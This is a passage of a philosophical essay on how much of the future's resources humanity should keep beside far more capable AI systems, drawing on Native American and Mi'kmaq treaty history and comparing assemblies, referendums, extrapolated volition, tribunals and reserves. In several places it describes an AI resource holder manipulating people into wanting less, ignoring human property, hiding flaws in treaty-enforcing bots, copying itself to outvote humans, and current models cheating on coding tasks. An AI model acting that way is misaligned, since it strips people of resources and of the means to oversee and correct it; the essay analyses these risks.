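Humans can also be paternalistic towards one another. A majority might decide that humanity should have 10,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives, and the cities and machines to use it, because it thinks a good human life requires that much. Some people would want less. Others might want more so they could become something other than human, and the majority might refuse because it thought the change would be bad for them. If it refused because there wasn't enough light for everyone, the dispute would be about justice rather than paternalism, as it was with the AI judge.

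The majority could also restrict people who needed no protection. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it also restricts people other than those it is meant to protect. For example, a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. A majority might forbid anyone to give up part of their share, to protect people who would do so foolishly. That rule would also bind a religious order whose members had taken vows of poverty after years of thought. The members would have votes, which an AI judge might not have given them, but too few to stop the majority from deciding what was good for them.

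## What happens when the party with the resources sets the bar?

Paternalists mean to help the people they overrule. A resource holder that sets humanity's threshold has a motive to set it low, because it keeps whatever humans do not receive. The United States and Canada have been in a similar position. They controlled land and fish that Indigenous peoples had used for centuries, and their legislators, judges and officials decided how much those peoples needed.

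### 160 acres

In the 1880s most Native American tribes held their reservations in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the President divide a reservation into individual plots "whenever in his opinion" the land was suitable for farming and grazing. The law, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, set the size of each plot as a fraction of a 640-acre section.

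| Recipient | Fraction of a section | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a family | 1/4 | 160 |
| Single person over 18 | 1/8 | 80 |
| Orphan under 18 | 1/8 | 80 |
| Any other single person under 18 | 1/16 | 40 |

People received more land if their plots were good only for grazing, and smaller plots if the reservation could not supply the full amounts. The list omits wives and children born after the President ordered the division. People could choose their own plots, but a government agent could choose for anyone who had not done so within four years.

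The largest plot was the same size as the farm the Homestead Act of 1862 had offered settlers. That size reflected what a family needed if it farmed as settlers did, but many Native families did not farm that way.

Imagine a tribe of 200 couples with three young children each, on a reservation of 200,000 acres. Each family would receive 280 acres, 160 for the couple and 40 for each child, and the whole tribe would receive 56,000. The other 144,000 acres, or 72% of the reservation, would be "surplus".

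The Act let the government buy this land from the tribe, and any farmland it bought had to go to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. The tribe had to consent to the sale, but the payment stayed in the US Treasury, where Congress could spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".

Even a requirement of consent did not protect the Kiowa. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), their leader Lone Wolf objected that Congress had opened their reservation to settlers without the approval of three-quarters of the adult men, which an 1867 treaty required. The US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith.

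Native American landholdings fell 65%, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy, according to the reference article *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. Most of the loss came from government sales of surplus land to homesteaders. The people who kept plots often received poor land and little help to farm it. The government often spent no more than $10 per person a year on farm equipment, and it often made owners lease out land it judged they were not using productively.

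Dawes intended the law to benefit Native Americans, according to Hanover College's *The Dawes Severalty Act*. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years so that nobody could trick the owner into selling it. In 1928, 41 years after the Act passed, the Department of the Interior issued the Meriam Report, which documented the policy's failures, according to the reference article *Dawes General Allotment Act*.

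### A limit on salmon

In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up millions of acres to the United States. They kept the right to take fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The state later argued that this gave tribal members only the same opportunity to fish as everyone else. In 1979 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that the treaties secured the tribes a share of each run of fish and that the division should start from half of the fish that people could safely harvest (judgment on FindLaw).

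They also capped the tribes' share at half. The tribes had a right to "so much as, but no more than, is necessary" for a moderate living. If a tribe dwindled to a few members, or found other income and abandoned its fisheries, a court could reduce its share.

The tribes' share is half the harvest or the number of fish that a moderate living requires, whichever is smaller. Suppose they need 300,000 fish. From a harvest of a million, the moderate-living standard limits them to 300,000, and everyone else shares 700,000. From a harvest of 400,000, the 50% rule limits them to 200,000, although their needs have not changed. No similar rule limits how much other fishers can earn from their part of the catch.

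The judges also decided which fish counted towards the tribes' share. The trial court had left out fish that tribal members caught on their reservations or used for food and ceremonies. The Supreme Court counted both, which left the tribes fewer fish to sell.

Even so, the ruling gave the tribes far more than the state had been willing to concede. A federal court could enforce it, and had already taken over management of the fisheries after state agencies resisted its orders. Federal judges later also treated a moderate living as a minimum. In 2016 an appeals court held that Washington had broken the treaties by building road culverts that blocked salmon, partly because the tribes could no longer catch enough for a moderate living. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2018, which left that ruling in place.

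### A livelihood without a definition

Donald Marshall Jr., a Mi'kmaq man from Nova Scotia, caught and sold 463 pounds of eels without a licence, using an illegal net in the closed season. In *R. v. Marshall* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada acquitted him by five to two because of treaties his people had made with the British in 1760 and 1761. During the negotiations, Mi'kmaq leaders had asked for trading posts that would supply them with "necessaries" in exchange for furs. The majority concluded that the treaties protected a right to hunt, fish and trade for necessaries, which it took to mean, in modern terms, a moderate livelihood and not "the open-ended accumulation of wealth". A word the leaders had used to ask for goods now limited what their descendants could earn under the treaties.

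The Supreme Court of Canada described a moderate livelihood as "food, clothing and housing, supplemented by a few amenities", but did not specify an income or a catch size. The government could set catch limits as long as they could reasonably be expected to give Mi'kmaq families a moderate livelihood by present-day standards. In setting the limits, the government would therefore decide how many amenities counted as "a few".

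On 17 September 2020, the judgment's 21st anniversary, the Sipekne'katik First Nation opened its own lobster fishery at Saulnierville, Nova Scotia. A Canadian House of Commons committee called it the first moderate livelihood fishery that a Mi'kmaw community had regulated itself. Commercial fishers objected that fishing outside the federal season threatened lobster stocks, and pointed out that the courts had upheld the government's right to regulate.

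Many people from the community have since been arrested or had fishing gear seized, according to the radio station Surge 105. In 2021 the First Nation sued the federal government, and by late 2024 the two sides were negotiating over what the term meant. The First Nation's lawyer, Ronald Pink, told a judge that the parties had "never really communicated about the issues in living memory" before their 17 mediation meetings, and that they were now close to a conclusion, Global News reported. But in June 2025 the First Nation dropped its case without announcing a deal or giving a reason, according to CFJC Today's *N.S. Mi'kmaq band drops case arguing federal rules don't apply to its lobster fishery* (2025).

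The commercial fishers also went to court to stop the fishery. Burnaby House's *Nova Scotia Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Sipekne'katik First Nation Lobster Fishery* (2026), an article on a small news site across the country, reports that a judge dismissed their lawsuit. Even if the report is correct, the meaning of a moderate livelihood remained open.

Other communities have worked with the government. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Pictou Landing First Nation to pursue spring moderate livelihood lobster fishery* (2022) announced that members of that First Nation would fish under the community's own plan, with federal authorisation. The community has a say in how its fishery works but still needs the government's permission. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), prepared for the fisheries minister in June 2026, emphasises such agreements and more than $1 billion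 of spending over 25 years. The First Nation and the government have still not announced an agreed definition of a moderate livelihood.

### How self-interest lowers a threshold

The party that sets the threshold can favour itself without lying about what anyone needs, by leaving some needs out. In the Dawes Act of 1887, Congress counted land for farming and grazing, but left out much of what tribes had used land for, as well as wives and future children. It then treated the remaining land as spare. In practice, the Act shifted the burden of justification from settlers who wanted the land to tribes who wanted to keep it.

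The fishing judgments turned a moderate living from a minimum into a maximum. Even if it is important that people have a moderate living, they may still have a claim to more. The view that they don't is the negative thesis of sufficientarianism, and it benefits whoever receives everything above the line. Bostrom and Shulman offered their three levels for humanity as minimums, but a resource holder could adopt the smallest one and declare humanity's claims satisfied.

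The stronger party can also choose whom it deals with. According to the 1979 judgment, American negotiators grouped loose bands into tribes and appointed many of the chiefs who signed the treaties. A resource holder that wanted humans to accept a low figure could likewise look for the humans most likely to accept it.

A simple model shows why better judgement would not remove the problem. Let *n* be the amount that humans really need, *s* the threshold that the holder sets, and *v* the value to the holder of each unit it keeps. Suppose that underpaying humans also costs the holder something, through its conscience, a court or public protest, and that this cost is *c*(*n* − *s*)²/2, which grows faster as the shortfall grows. The holder does best at the point where keeping one more unit would cost it as much as the unit is worth:

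*v* = *c*(*n* − *s*), so *s* = *n* − *v*/*c*

If the true need is 100 and *c* is 1, a holder that values each unit at 5 sets the threshold at 95. One that values each unit at 50 sets it at 50, and one that values each unit at 100 or more sets it at zero. The holder in this model knows exactly what humans need and still offers less. Humans get more only if the holder values the resources less or loses more by giving too little.

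An outside judge raises that cost. In 1903 the Kiowa had no court that would question Congress, but by 1979 the Washington tribes had one that would overrule a state. Welfare ministries also save money by setting benefits low, but the German judges who reviewed the Hartz IV calculation made officials justify each deduction. Without such a judge, *c* depends mainly on the holder's own conscience.

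### Changing what people want

A resource holder could also keep the definition of enough and change the people it applies to. If enough depends on contentment, as Harry Frankfurt held, the holder could lower the amount that counts as enough by making people content with less. Suppose humans want 10,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives, and the holder makes them content with 1,000 times. Nine-tenths of the light they had wanted becomes available for other uses, and everyone may sincerely report having enough.

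The US government tried to change Native Americans in a similar way. The National Archives explains that officials expected people who farmed and dressed like white Americans to gradually give up their "Indian-ness", after which the government would no longer need to look after them. The Dawes Act gave citizenship to people who received allotments and to those who left their tribes and adopted "the habits of civilized life". But schools, money and force did not give officials enough control over what people valued, and the policy failed to destroy tribal communities on most reservations.

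Bostrom and Shulman suggest that powerful AI systems could easily persuade humans, and that advances in neurotechnology could allow fairly precise control of human motivation. They are especially concerned that someone might alter her motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that her new motives would then make her unwilling to change back. If such a change removed humans' wish to settle beyond Earth, later votes would not reveal a problem, because nobody would want to go anymore.

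In experiments, conversations with chatbots already shift people's views, including their moral judgements. But a changed opinion on one question is very different from a lasting change in what someone wants from life. A persuasive AI could also encourage people to ask for more.

An AI might legitimately persuade people to want less, for example by truthfully explaining that most people who expected to want a private moon would soon tire of it. Robert Huseby's version of the contentment test excludes contentment that comes from manipulation, but somebody has to tell manipulation from a good argument. If the resource holder makes that judgement, it will be deciding whether its own methods were fair.

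Bostrom and Shulman propose stricter standards for informed consent, limits on people's exposure to extremely persuasive systems, and guardian AIs to help people deal with them. Digital minds could also save copies of themselves, and an earlier copy could veto a change after seeing its effects. Humans cannot do this, but they could record what they wanted before the persuasion began. A guardian AI would help only if the resource holder did not control it.

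### Generosity without limits on power

Suppose the holder does none of this. It gives humans 10,000 times Earth's present sunlight every year and never tries to change their minds, but it could stop at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that these humans are not free. He understands freedom as non-domination, which means that no one, however kind, has unchecked power over you.

Pettit uses the example of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. The law and customs of the time would let him forbid much more. For Pettit, Nora is unfree the whole time, because she can do what she wants only as long as Torvald allows it. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, she would lose a little of it only when he said no.

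The Canadian judges similarly objected that Marshall could exercise his treaty right only at the minister's "absolute discretion". A minister who approved every application would still have had that discretion.

People who relied on the goodwill of the party with the resources would have reason to flatter it, avoid complaining and ask for less than they thought they needed. Their requests would then be poor evidence of how much was enough.

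Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the probability of interference matters more than the power to interfere. On their view, humans would lose very little freedom if the holder was almost certain to remain generous. But if the holder had even a 1% chance each year of changing its mind, the arrangement would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

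The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that any group strong enough to restrain the powerful could itself dominate people. Only something of comparable power could restrain a party with vastly more resources than humans, and humans would then be at the restrainer's mercy instead.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss a possible safeguard called a "treaty bot", an AI system that permanently enforces an agreement. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together, as long as both could understand it and detect hidden flaws. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the system and the more capable party could inspect it, which would make it harder for the more capable party to hide something inside. That fails if the less capable party can't design a system that is capable enough. Humans would have the best chance of building a treaty bot before the gap in ability became very large.

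### Would the holder bother to take humanity's share?

A common reply to these worries is that humanity's share would be too small to be worth taking. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems would need only a slight concern for human welfare to keep humanity alive and comfortable, just as humans probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very few resources and was completely safe. On this view, humans would lose almost all the resources of the universe but could live very well on the rest.

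The reply works best for a holder whose wants are nearly satisfied. Suppose the holder values each doubling of its resources equally. Giving up 0.01% would then matter to it about one seven-thousandth as much as a doubling, and even a faint interest in human welfare could outweigh that loss.

A total utilitarian holder would judge the same share by how many digital minds it could run instead. The 0.01% compromise, applied to the Sun's output alone, would give humans 3.8 × 10²² watts. If a digital mind could run on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, that would be enough for 1.9 × 10²¹ minds, or about 240 billion for every living human. Even the sunlight that reaches Earth now could run about a million minds for each of us.

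If the holder counts each of these minds as a life worth living, taking the share is a very large gain, however small a fraction of the total it is. In the same way, a relief charity with a budget of billions would refuse to spend $10,000 on a banquet. In the model above, *v* is high, and *c* may be low because the holder's conscience would favour taking the share. Humans might therefore be safer beside a selfish holder with modest wants than beside a conscientious one that wanted to create as much well-being as possible.

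A commenter on the essay repeats an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is like $4.50 out of a $10 billion fortune, yet billionaires don't give $4.50 to everyone who would like it. Other commenters answer that humanity would be one conspicuous case, not one of billions of small requests. They add that people already spend something on preserving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be enough to keep humans alive.

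Leaving Earth to humans could also mean giving up more than the planet's size suggests. Other commenters point out that an AI system might want Earth's matter and energy to start expanding sooner. Another reply concedes that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The AI might regard this as preserving the species, but few people would consider it enough.

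Even if the party holding the resources preserved humanity, it might give humanity far less than Bostrom and Shulman's minimums. The essay estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. With a hundred billion stars in each, a quadrillionth of the total for each person would be 400,000 stars. The holder could instead leave the whole species a single star and still consider itself generous.

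If humanity's share is too small for the party holding the resources to gain anything by reducing it, humans can reply that the holder would also lose almost nothing by doubling it. A holder that refused would show that the resources mattered to it after all.

### Would human property survive?

Humans would depend less on the goodwill of whoever holds the resources if they already owned what they needed. Some people expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy planets or galaxies. In 2026, writers on AI forums debated whether human property rights could survive beside much more powerful AI systems.

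Sceptics argue that ownership lasts only as long as someone has the power to enforce it. A stronger party could ignore a government's land register, much as the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold. AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid fighting each other, but they would have no obvious reason to respect humans' property too. Even a system that obeyed human law might persuade people to sign away everything they own.

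The Washington treaties show how unequal such negotiations can be. An interpreter explained the terms in a trading jargon that had about 300 words and no equivalents for many of those terms. Many listeners understood the jargon poorly or not at all. Humans could be in the same position if an AI system negotiated with them about ideas that had no human equivalent.

Defenders of property rights reply that AI systems may keep following the rules their developers set, including instructions to obey the law and corporate boards. Wealthy people and politicians would want to preserve the existing order, and rapid change would leave little time to replace it. Anyone trying to secretly take control of a company's AI systems would need engineers' help, and the engineers might refuse or alert the government.

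The sceptics answer that a whole company could pursue its own interests at everyone else's expense. They also point out that current systems still cheat on programming tasks despite their training, and that new elites have often replaced old ones when technology changed. An AI system that cared about everyone might see little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

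The history of treaties gives some support to both sides. Congress overrode its treaty with the Kiowa. But Canadian judges enforced Marshall's treaty rights 239 years after the first treaties, and American judges enforced the Washington treaties after more than 120. These old claims survived a large difference in power because the stronger societies kept records and had judges who took their own governments' promises seriously. When the judges restored the rights, however, they limited them to a moderate living.

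### Where the comparison fails

Settlers wanted the same farmland and fish that Indigenous peoples were using. More capable AI systems might want different things, and could get most of their energy and materials from space. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that advanced AI systems would have no practical use for humans and so, unlike the rulers of many conquered peoples, no motive to exploit them.

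But being useful can also protect people. When the Washington tribes signed their treaties, they made up about three-quarters of the territory's population and caught most of the fish that settlers ate, so the American negotiators had practical reasons to let them keep fishing. Humans who could neither work for a resource holder nor threaten it would have less to bargain with.

The moral claims could also differ, because digital minds might gain far more than humans from the same resources. A settler family didn't benefit from 160 acres much more than a Native family would have, so the settlers' needs gave Congress a poor excuse for taking Native land. But the government also appealed to productive use to justify forcing Native owners to lease their land. A resource holder that made the same argument against humans would need to support it with evidence that others could check.

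Humanity today has one advantage that colonised peoples lacked, because it is building the first AI systems that might come to control the resources. Native Americans had no chance to shape the values of Congress before it governed them. People might be able to give AI systems a lasting concern for human welfare, although nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Colonised peoples, however, could learn their rulers' languages, train as lawyers and win allies among the voters. Marshall's lawyers and the judges who heard his case could understand each other's arguments. Humans might not be able to follow the reasoning of a far more capable AI that held the resources, even if it listened to them.

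## How could humanity set its own threshold fairly?

If a resource holder shouldn't judge its own case because it gains by setting humanity's threshold low, then humans shouldn't judge theirs either. They would gain from a high threshold that leaves less for other minds.

Courts apply this principle strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Cottenham had made as Lord Chancellor in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it, although nobody claimed that the shares had influenced him. Yet judges sometimes have to rule on their own interests because no one else can. In 1980 the US Supreme Court decided a case about the pay of federal judges, including its own members, because any federal judge who might have replaced them had the same interest.

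Humans could also plead necessity to justify setting their own threshold, if everyone else able to set it were a digital mind with a competing claim. Digital minds could make the same plea, so the principle favours neither side and instead supports procedures in which both take part, or in which people choose before they know who will benefit.

### Voters who copy themselves

Bostrom and Shulman point out that giving every mind one vote stops working as a fair way to include both humans and AIs once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause. Suppose a digital mind that wants humanity to have a small share copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. After 33 days there would be 2³³ of them, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of living humans.

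Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their own voting power with their copies. If a mind made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would gain it no voting power. But a copy that had lived its own life for a century would still have only a thousandth of a vote. The rule also doesn't settle who starts with a whole vote. Humans would be judging their own case if they gave whole votes only to themselves, but if every separately designed mind got one, a company could gain votes by designing a billion slightly different minds.

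Humans could rig the vote as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect humanity would be to create a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer consent like this, and answer in part that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default to respect. That may excuse the programmers, but the minds' votes still wouldn't be evidence that humanity's share is fair, because the minds were designed to support it.

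A headcount can't settle a dispute between two groups when either can create more members. An agreement between the groups avoids this problem because each can decide for itself how to reach its own position, but someone still has to decide who belongs to which group.

### Who belongs to humanity?

Even people alive now, the obvious members of humanity, may be hard to classify as either human or AI. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate computer emulation of someone's brain could count as that person surviving. Someone who survived this way would presumably keep her claim to a human share, and she could make a million copies of herself.

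Future people can't vote on the threshold, which will partly determine how many of them exist. If each person has a claim to a fixed amount, humanity's total share grows with its population. A population that grew by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years. Humans who wanted limits on how fast digital minds could multiply would have to accept some limit of their own. Fixing humanity's total share would avoid this problem, but a generation that had many children would leave less for each of its descendants.

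The dead can't vote either, but Bostrom and Shulman find it very plausible that they should receive some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. If about a hundred billion people have died, equal shares for everyone who has ever lived would give the dead more than 92%. If the dead received 1%, each living person would get around 1,240 times as much as each dead person. The living would also have to decide what the dead wanted, and many past generations would have objected to sharing the world with machines.

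Some living people would object too. They might believe that no machine should hold most of the world's resources, or that God rather than a committee decides what humans are owed. A few communities avoid contact with outsiders and would never hear of the plan. Neither group should have to endorse the arrangement to benefit from it. Because accepting a share could look like approval, others could hold their portion in trust.

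### A global citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The 2021 Global Assembly, which civil society groups organised, was the first to draw its members from the whole world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers used NASA population data to pick 100 points on the map, favouring places where more people live. Near each point, a local organisation looked for candidates by knocking on doors and stopping people in the street. The organisers then selected members who together resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change.

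Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the result. Members spent 68 hours online over 11 weeks, heard experts, talked in small groups through translators, and wrote a declaration that organisers took to COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. According to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators, all but two of the 100 finished. Taking part was much harder for some than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to the next village to join the calls, then went back for her night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

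The members' opinions were less varied than their backgrounds. Most wanted faster and fairer action on climate change, but few questioned economic growth or doubted that the climate was changing. Curato and colleagues think the experts may have helped narrow the discussion. Members often saw the facilitators as teachers and the experts' recorded talks as the most important source of knowledge, and they had little chance to question the experts. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation was not fully independent, though she and her colleagues do criticise the organisers.

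The same weakness would be worse in an assembly on humanity's threshold, because an AI judge might be the main expert. Members who treated it as a teacher would probably repeat its figure. Organisers could run several assemblies at once and give each one experts with a different view. If each assembly's figure matched its experts' views, people would know that the experts had really chosen it. Letting members question witnesses directly, as Curato and colleagues recommend, would also help.

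A successor to the 2021 assembly met from January to March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. Democracy Without Borders reported a plan for 300 members, but the assembly had 105, from 60 countries and territories. They met for 42 hours, over a third less than in 2021. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the lottery for members had quotas to stop large countries from dominating, and it slightly favoured places most vulnerable to climate change. The members' recommendations are in Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. Their question was how to change food systems so that "everyone has enough to nourish themselves". It did not cover how much is enough.

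An assembly this small can easily miss minorities. If organisers drew 105 people at random, a group making up 1% of humanity would have a 35% chance of being left out, and a group making up 0.1% would have a 90% chance. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but they have to know in advance which ones matter. People who reject the arrangement might also refuse to come.

Even a perfect assembly can only advise. The 2021 organisers had no agreed way to pass their results to governments, and Curato and colleagues judge that their influence on COP26 was limited. The 2026 project tried to improve on this by supporting Brazil's plan for a "Citizens' Track" in the UN climate talks. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), researchers and campaigners proposed a similar track for AI in July 2026. They have collected more than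 80 examples of public participation on AI from the past five years, involving over 200,000 people. But according to Tech Policy Press's *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*, few such experiments have had a "power literate change strategy", meaning a realistic plan for dealing with people in power.

### Ratification by states or by referendum

Citizens can give an assembly's advice legal force by voting on it. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed. Ireland had a constitution that a referendum could amend and a government that obeyed the result. The world has no such constitution or government, so governments would probably need to ratify a treaty to set a global threshold.

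Any rule for counting states is contentious because they differ greatly in size. The 129 least populous of the United Nations' 193 members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's people. If votes were weighted by population instead, India and China would together hold over a third of them. Many governments do not speak for their citizens, and some have overruled Indigenous peoples about what those peoples needed.

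A worldwide referendum would bypass governments, but whoever wrote the question would have a lot of power. Suppose most people want 10,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives, but the ballot offers only 100 times or the present amount. Most of them would vote for 100 times, and the resource holder could then announce that humanity had chosen it.

Voters could each name a figure instead, with the median becoming the threshold, which would remove the reward for exaggeration. Imagine five voters who want 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000 times Earth's sunlight. The median is 10,000. If the last voter claims to want a billion, the median stays at 10,000, but the average rises from 27,200 to about 200 million. A voter who wants less than the median can't pull it down by naming an even lower figure. Each person does best by naming the figure she really wants, as long as she prefers results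 closer to it.

Using the median human's threshold doesn't protect people from persuasion, since an AI could lower it by convincing enough of them to want less. It also doesn't solve the problem of humans judging their own case, because if nearly every human would like a larger share at somebody else's expense, the median human would too. Ratification can show that humans authorise a position, but digital minds would still have to agree before it could bind them.

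A majority vote could also bind people who voted against the result. States might reduce the harm by letting individuals and communities give up part of their own share, or use it as they liked. That would not satisfy anyone who thought the total was far too low.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out and act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants B.

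Under this proposal, an AI would model each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, had more time to think, understood themselves better and had more contact with other people. It would then act where the predicted wishes strongly agreed and leave matters open where they did not.

Yudkowsky names three things that make a prediction of someone's wishes less reliable. "Spread" means that her wishes could go several ways. "Muddle" means that they conflict, as when she would want a banana only if she didn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now. All three could affect a threshold. With spread, for example, someone might come to want a quiet life on Earth or a thousand new worlds, depending on choices she has not yet made.

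Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This standard would probably rule out a sufficiency threshold that left people barely alive, since almost nobody would want that after reflection. It wouldn't settle whether the threshold should be 10,000 or 11,000 times Earth's sunlight unless people's considered wishes somehow converged on one of them.

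The first objection is that nobody knows how to do it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as far too difficult for a first attempt at a machine smarter than humans, though perhaps suitable for a second. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

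People's considered wishes might also conflict. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that disagreement on some questions is harmless. If people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, an AI can protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. This works for pizza because everyone can have a different topping. But humanity's total share is a single figure, so if the AI didn't set it, someone else would.

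An AI could try to settle the disagreement by bargaining, but a small and spiteful minority could exploit some forms of bargaining. On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts an example of this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if talks fail, the AI picks one person at random and does whatever that person wants. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. The others' expected value from failed talks is

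0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future is worth 0, so the others would do better to give the spiteful 1% all the resources in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky takes this as a decisive reason not to start from a random dictator. The rule for what happens if talks fail can therefore matter more than anything people say during them.

The proposal also leaves humans judging their own case, because it consults only the humans alive now. Digital minds would matter to the extent that humans, on reflection, cared about them. Arbital argues that a minority strongly opposed to hurting animals could be enough to protect them, since few people would gain much from hurting them. Humans might gain a good deal from a larger share of the stars, so digital minds could not rely on the same protection.

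Ordinary people also could not check the AI's prediction. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thinks AI systems call for different precautions, but an AI that told protesting humans they would be happy with less would be in much the same position as the politician. His preference for caution suggests a safer use of the idea, in which an AI could warn people that they would regret accepting a tiny share forever but leave the decision to them.

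### A joint tribunal or treaty

A tribunal could keep either side from judging its own case alone. Humans and digital minds would appoint equal numbers of members, and both sides would have to agree on who held the deciding vote. Neither side could gain seats by copying voters.

Both sides might bring exaggerated demands to such a tribunal. US baseball discourages these in pay disputes through final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. Suppose the tribunal privately thinks that 8,000 times Earth's sunlight is right and chooses the nearer figure. If humans ask for 20,000 and digital minds offer 2,000, the digital minds win. If humans had asked for 12,000, they would have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate. But digital minds might be able to predict the tribunal's thinking much better than humans could,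 and so make better offers.

Choosing the digital members would be difficult because the humans who built them could make them easy to please. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard for digital minds, since someone could engineer it, or an unusually compliant mind could make many copies of itself.

Once the two sides agreed on a treaty, it would need enforcing. Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots could do this, even for promises that depend on judgement and would be hard to write into an ordinary contract, such as a promise not to manipulate people. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. But many treaty bots would have to be at least as capable as a human, so people would struggle to find any flaw that the more capable party had hidden in one.

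People who can't test an AI system themselves might rely on experts who can. Bostrom and Shulman describe chains of trust in which each group relies on experts it already trusts. If different groups' experts approve different systems, and those systems agree, people without technical knowledge would have some reason to accept their shared answer. But the experts would all have to be able to find a flaw that a much more capable AI was trying to hide.

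A party can more easily trust an enforcement system that its own people built for its own use. Humans could therefore build one to stop themselves from breaking the treaty, for example by claiming more than they had agreed to. It would not restrain the resource holder, whom humans would have more reason to fear. It could also make a bad treaty permanent as easily as a good one.

### A reserve before the debate

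Another way to reduce bias is to guarantee people's safety first. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes that humans commit now to reserving Earth or the Solar System forever for everyone currently alive, before they debate what to do with the rest of the universe. People who fear that a debate could end in their own replacement have a strong motive to reject any argument for a future without humans, even a good one. Once they were safe, they could consider such arguments more fairly. The reserved area would be a tiny share of the star systems within reach, which could number a septillion (10²⁴) by the post's estimate.

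Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, yet the proposal treats the choice between reserving Earth and reserving the Solar System as a detail. Somebody would have to make that choice before the fair debate began. If only Earth were reserved for humans, others could surround the Sun with solar collectors, so the reserve would have to include enough sunlight. The promise would also have to cover the descendants of people alive today, or parents would still have reason to fear for their children.

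People guaranteed safety and a planet could still claim too much, such as a whole galaxy. But they would be acting more from desire than from fear for their lives, and it may be easier to persuade people to give up a luxury than a necessity.

One commenter on the post raises a different worry about giving everybody a share of the universe. Even if 95% of people strongly object to something, such as torturing copies of a controversial politician, the 0.1% or so who want it could still do it in their own share. Another commenter answers that general laws should apply everywhere. A reserve would therefore need laws as well as borders, and human control over it couldn't include the right to abuse any mind inside it, human or digital.

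The most serious danger is that the resource holder would treat the reserve as a full settlement, as judges did when they made a moderate living an upper limit. The promise could state that humans give up no further claims by accepting the reserve, and set a date for the wider debate. But by then, humans might have much less power than when they accepted it.

### How the five procedures compare

| Procedure | Protection from manipulation | Room for dissent | Chance to revise | Power to bind a stronger party |
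|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Time to discuss, but members lean on experts | Members can object; small groups may have no member | Good, because organisers can hold another | None |
| Ratification or referendum | Poor if one side writes the question or runs the campaign | Minorities can lose outright | Depends on the terms | None beyond parties that keep their word |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Good against slogans; poor against whoever builds the AI | Strong objections can outweigh weak support | Possibly good, but the AI might control it | Strong only if the AI itself holds the power |
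| Joint tribunal with a treaty bot | Depends on finding hidden flaws | Each side can refuse; minorities within a side may not be able to | Poor if the treaty is permanent | Strongest, if the bot works |
| Reserve before debate | Fairly good, because people can check borders | People keep their right to argue for more | Humans can ask for more later, but may be weaker | None without enforcement |

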